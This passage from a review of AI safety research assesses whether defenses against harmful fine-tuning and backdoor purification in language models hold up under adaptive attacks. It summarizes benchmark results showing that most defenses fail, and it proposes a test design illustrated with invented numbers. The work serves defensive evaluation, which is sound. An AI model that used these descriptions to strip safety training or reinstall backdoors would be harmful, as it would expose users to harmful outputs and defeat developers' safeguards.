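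Zloczower and colleagues conclude that continued training wears the defenses down because the model leaves the region in which they protect it. A simpler explanation for many of the runs is that some defenses may have had little resistance to this attack in the first place. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to show that each defense held under its original test and then failed as that test continued.

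The study has other limits. Each run used a single seed, which is a serious problem given what Qi and colleagues found. The study used one data set and one objective, and it did not test TAR, RepNoise or SEAM. The SAM method was designed to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, and the researchers adapted it to refusals, so its failure here is weak evidence about how well it works for its original purpose. They also used the same capability questions to choose the settings for four of the defenses. The attacks stopped at three epochs, so VAA on Zephyr might still fail under a longer one.

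Tracking the whole run is still clearly better than measuring once at the end. The testing framework *TamperTest* also tracks the whole run and summarizes each one in a single number, the tamper resistance integral. The relearning curve serves the same purpose for backdoors.

### Searching for the strongest attack

Besides training longer, an attacker can change the attack's settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models against nine attacks, using a search program to try 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. From these they kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most 10% of its original value. This limit excludes attacks that merely break the model. Without it, the search lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

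At least one attack on each of the 21 models raised harmfulness above 0.74, on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had defended and published. One of them, CRL, reached 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap arose because the model did not answer in the requested format, but most of it came from wrong answers.

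One of the nine attacks teaches the model to comply with harmful requests through a backdoor. It averaged 0.79 across the 21 models, slightly below the 0.82 of ordinary harmful fine-tuning. So these models, most of them undefended, learned the behaviour readily in this form too. But all the training data were harmful, and a model trained this way might comply even without the trigger, so the result is weak evidence about how easily a model learns a hidden backdoor.

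Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine did not keep harmfulness low, and they reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options.

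The defenses did better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data were harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against this attack, it lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered harmfulness on the instruction-tuned Llama from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, models with the tuned defenses still reached a harmfulness of 0.82 or higher.

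The weak attack resembles a company fine-tuning a purified model on public data that still contains some poison. Such a company doesn't search for the most damaging settings, and most of its data are clean. A defense that fails against a determined attacker could still help in this case, although the defense's tuning used the same kind of attack as the test.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed that two safeguards, TAR and SEAM, also fail even when the attacker does no fine-tuning.

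### Would a removed backdoor return in the same way?

All these studies measure whether a model complies with harmful requests or answers questions about hazardous subjects, both of which the original model could do before it was defended. Refusal training mostly teaches a model to withhold answers it can still give, so an attacker only has to undo that training. The main reason to expect a different result for backdoors is that, if purification removes a backdoor completely, the attacker has to teach the link between trigger and response from scratch.

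Complete removal seems possible in some settings, since Min and colleagues' exactly purified image classifiers relearned the backdoor about as slowly as clean models in a short test. Refusals have no comparable clean control, because researchers cannot easily obtain a capable chat model that never had the knowledge behind the harmful answers. The closest option is a model whose original training data was filtered to remove that knowledge.

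A backdoor attacker also faces more constraints, because the backdoor must stay inactive on ordinary inputs and people must keep using the model. These constraints rule out some settings the attacker could otherwise choose.

But complete removal gives little protection if clean models learn the backdoor as quickly as Fu and Gao's base model did. Lasting protection then requires immunization, and the results for harmful fine-tuning are directly relevant because the methods are the same. SAM, simulated attacks and noised activations all prepare a model for a limited attack, whatever behaviour the attacker wants to restore. Order effects, faulty training programs and badly chosen learning rates also arise from the training, so they could distort a backdoor test as easily as a test of harmful fine-tuning.

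On balance, claims that a model is immunized against a backdoor deserve about as much doubt as claims that one is immunized against harmful fine-tuning. Claims that a backdoor was removed deserve less doubt, provided a clean control model went through the same attacks.

Some backdoor experiments have changed the attack, but usually only one part of it. When Zhu and colleagues tested PAM on ten kinds of backdoor instead of four, its average ASR after retuning was about ten times as high as in the original tests. The OrthoPurify test varied the number of poisoned samples. In other experiments, the attacker adapted before the defense began, by disguising the features of triggered images or by training the backdoor into a flat region. These experiments show that an attacker who expects a certain purification method can resist it, but they don't test how easily a removed backdoor returns.

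### An adaptive test for backdoors

To measure removal, the design that Zloczower and colleagues used would need to track how long each model takes to learn the backdoor under each attack. Every trainable model learns the backdoor given enough triggered examples, so even the clean control would end near 100% after a long attack.

The following numbers are invented. They show how many training steps pass before the backdoor returns in two purified models and a clean control, under three attacks with different settings.

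| Attack | Clean control | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 150 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Model A never relearns faster than the control, so it shows no sign of a remaining backdoor. Under the first attack it takes two and a half times as long as the control, and a paper that reported only this attack could present it as strongly immunized. But an attacker who tries all three will use the third, which takes 15 steps on both models, so Model A has no immunization against that attacker.

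Model B relearns the backdoor at the same rate as the control under two of the attacks, but much faster under the other. That one result is enough to show that part of the backdoor remains, but a tester who ran only the first attack would have concluded that the removal was complete.

Removal and immunization therefore call for different comparisons. To test removal, the tester compares both models under the same attack and looks for any setting in which the purified one is faster. To test immunization, the tester finds the fastest attack on each model separately and compares the two times:

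$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} T_{\text{purified}}(a) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} T_{\text{clean}}(a),$$

where $T(a)$ is the number of steps until the backdoor returns under attack $a$. Each time should come from several seeds, because taking the minimum over single runs rewards luck. The tester also has to give both models the same number of attempts.

The test should also limit how much the attack can damage the model, like the 10% limit in *TamperBench*. For a backdoor, the limit should cover both clean accuracy and how often the model gives the attacker's response without the trigger. Without the second check, a model that always gave that response would count as having a working backdoor.

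Searching over attack settings and seeds takes little compute for image classifiers. The retuning attack by Min and colleagues runs for five epochs on 1,000 images, so a hundred such attacks process as many images as ten epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10.
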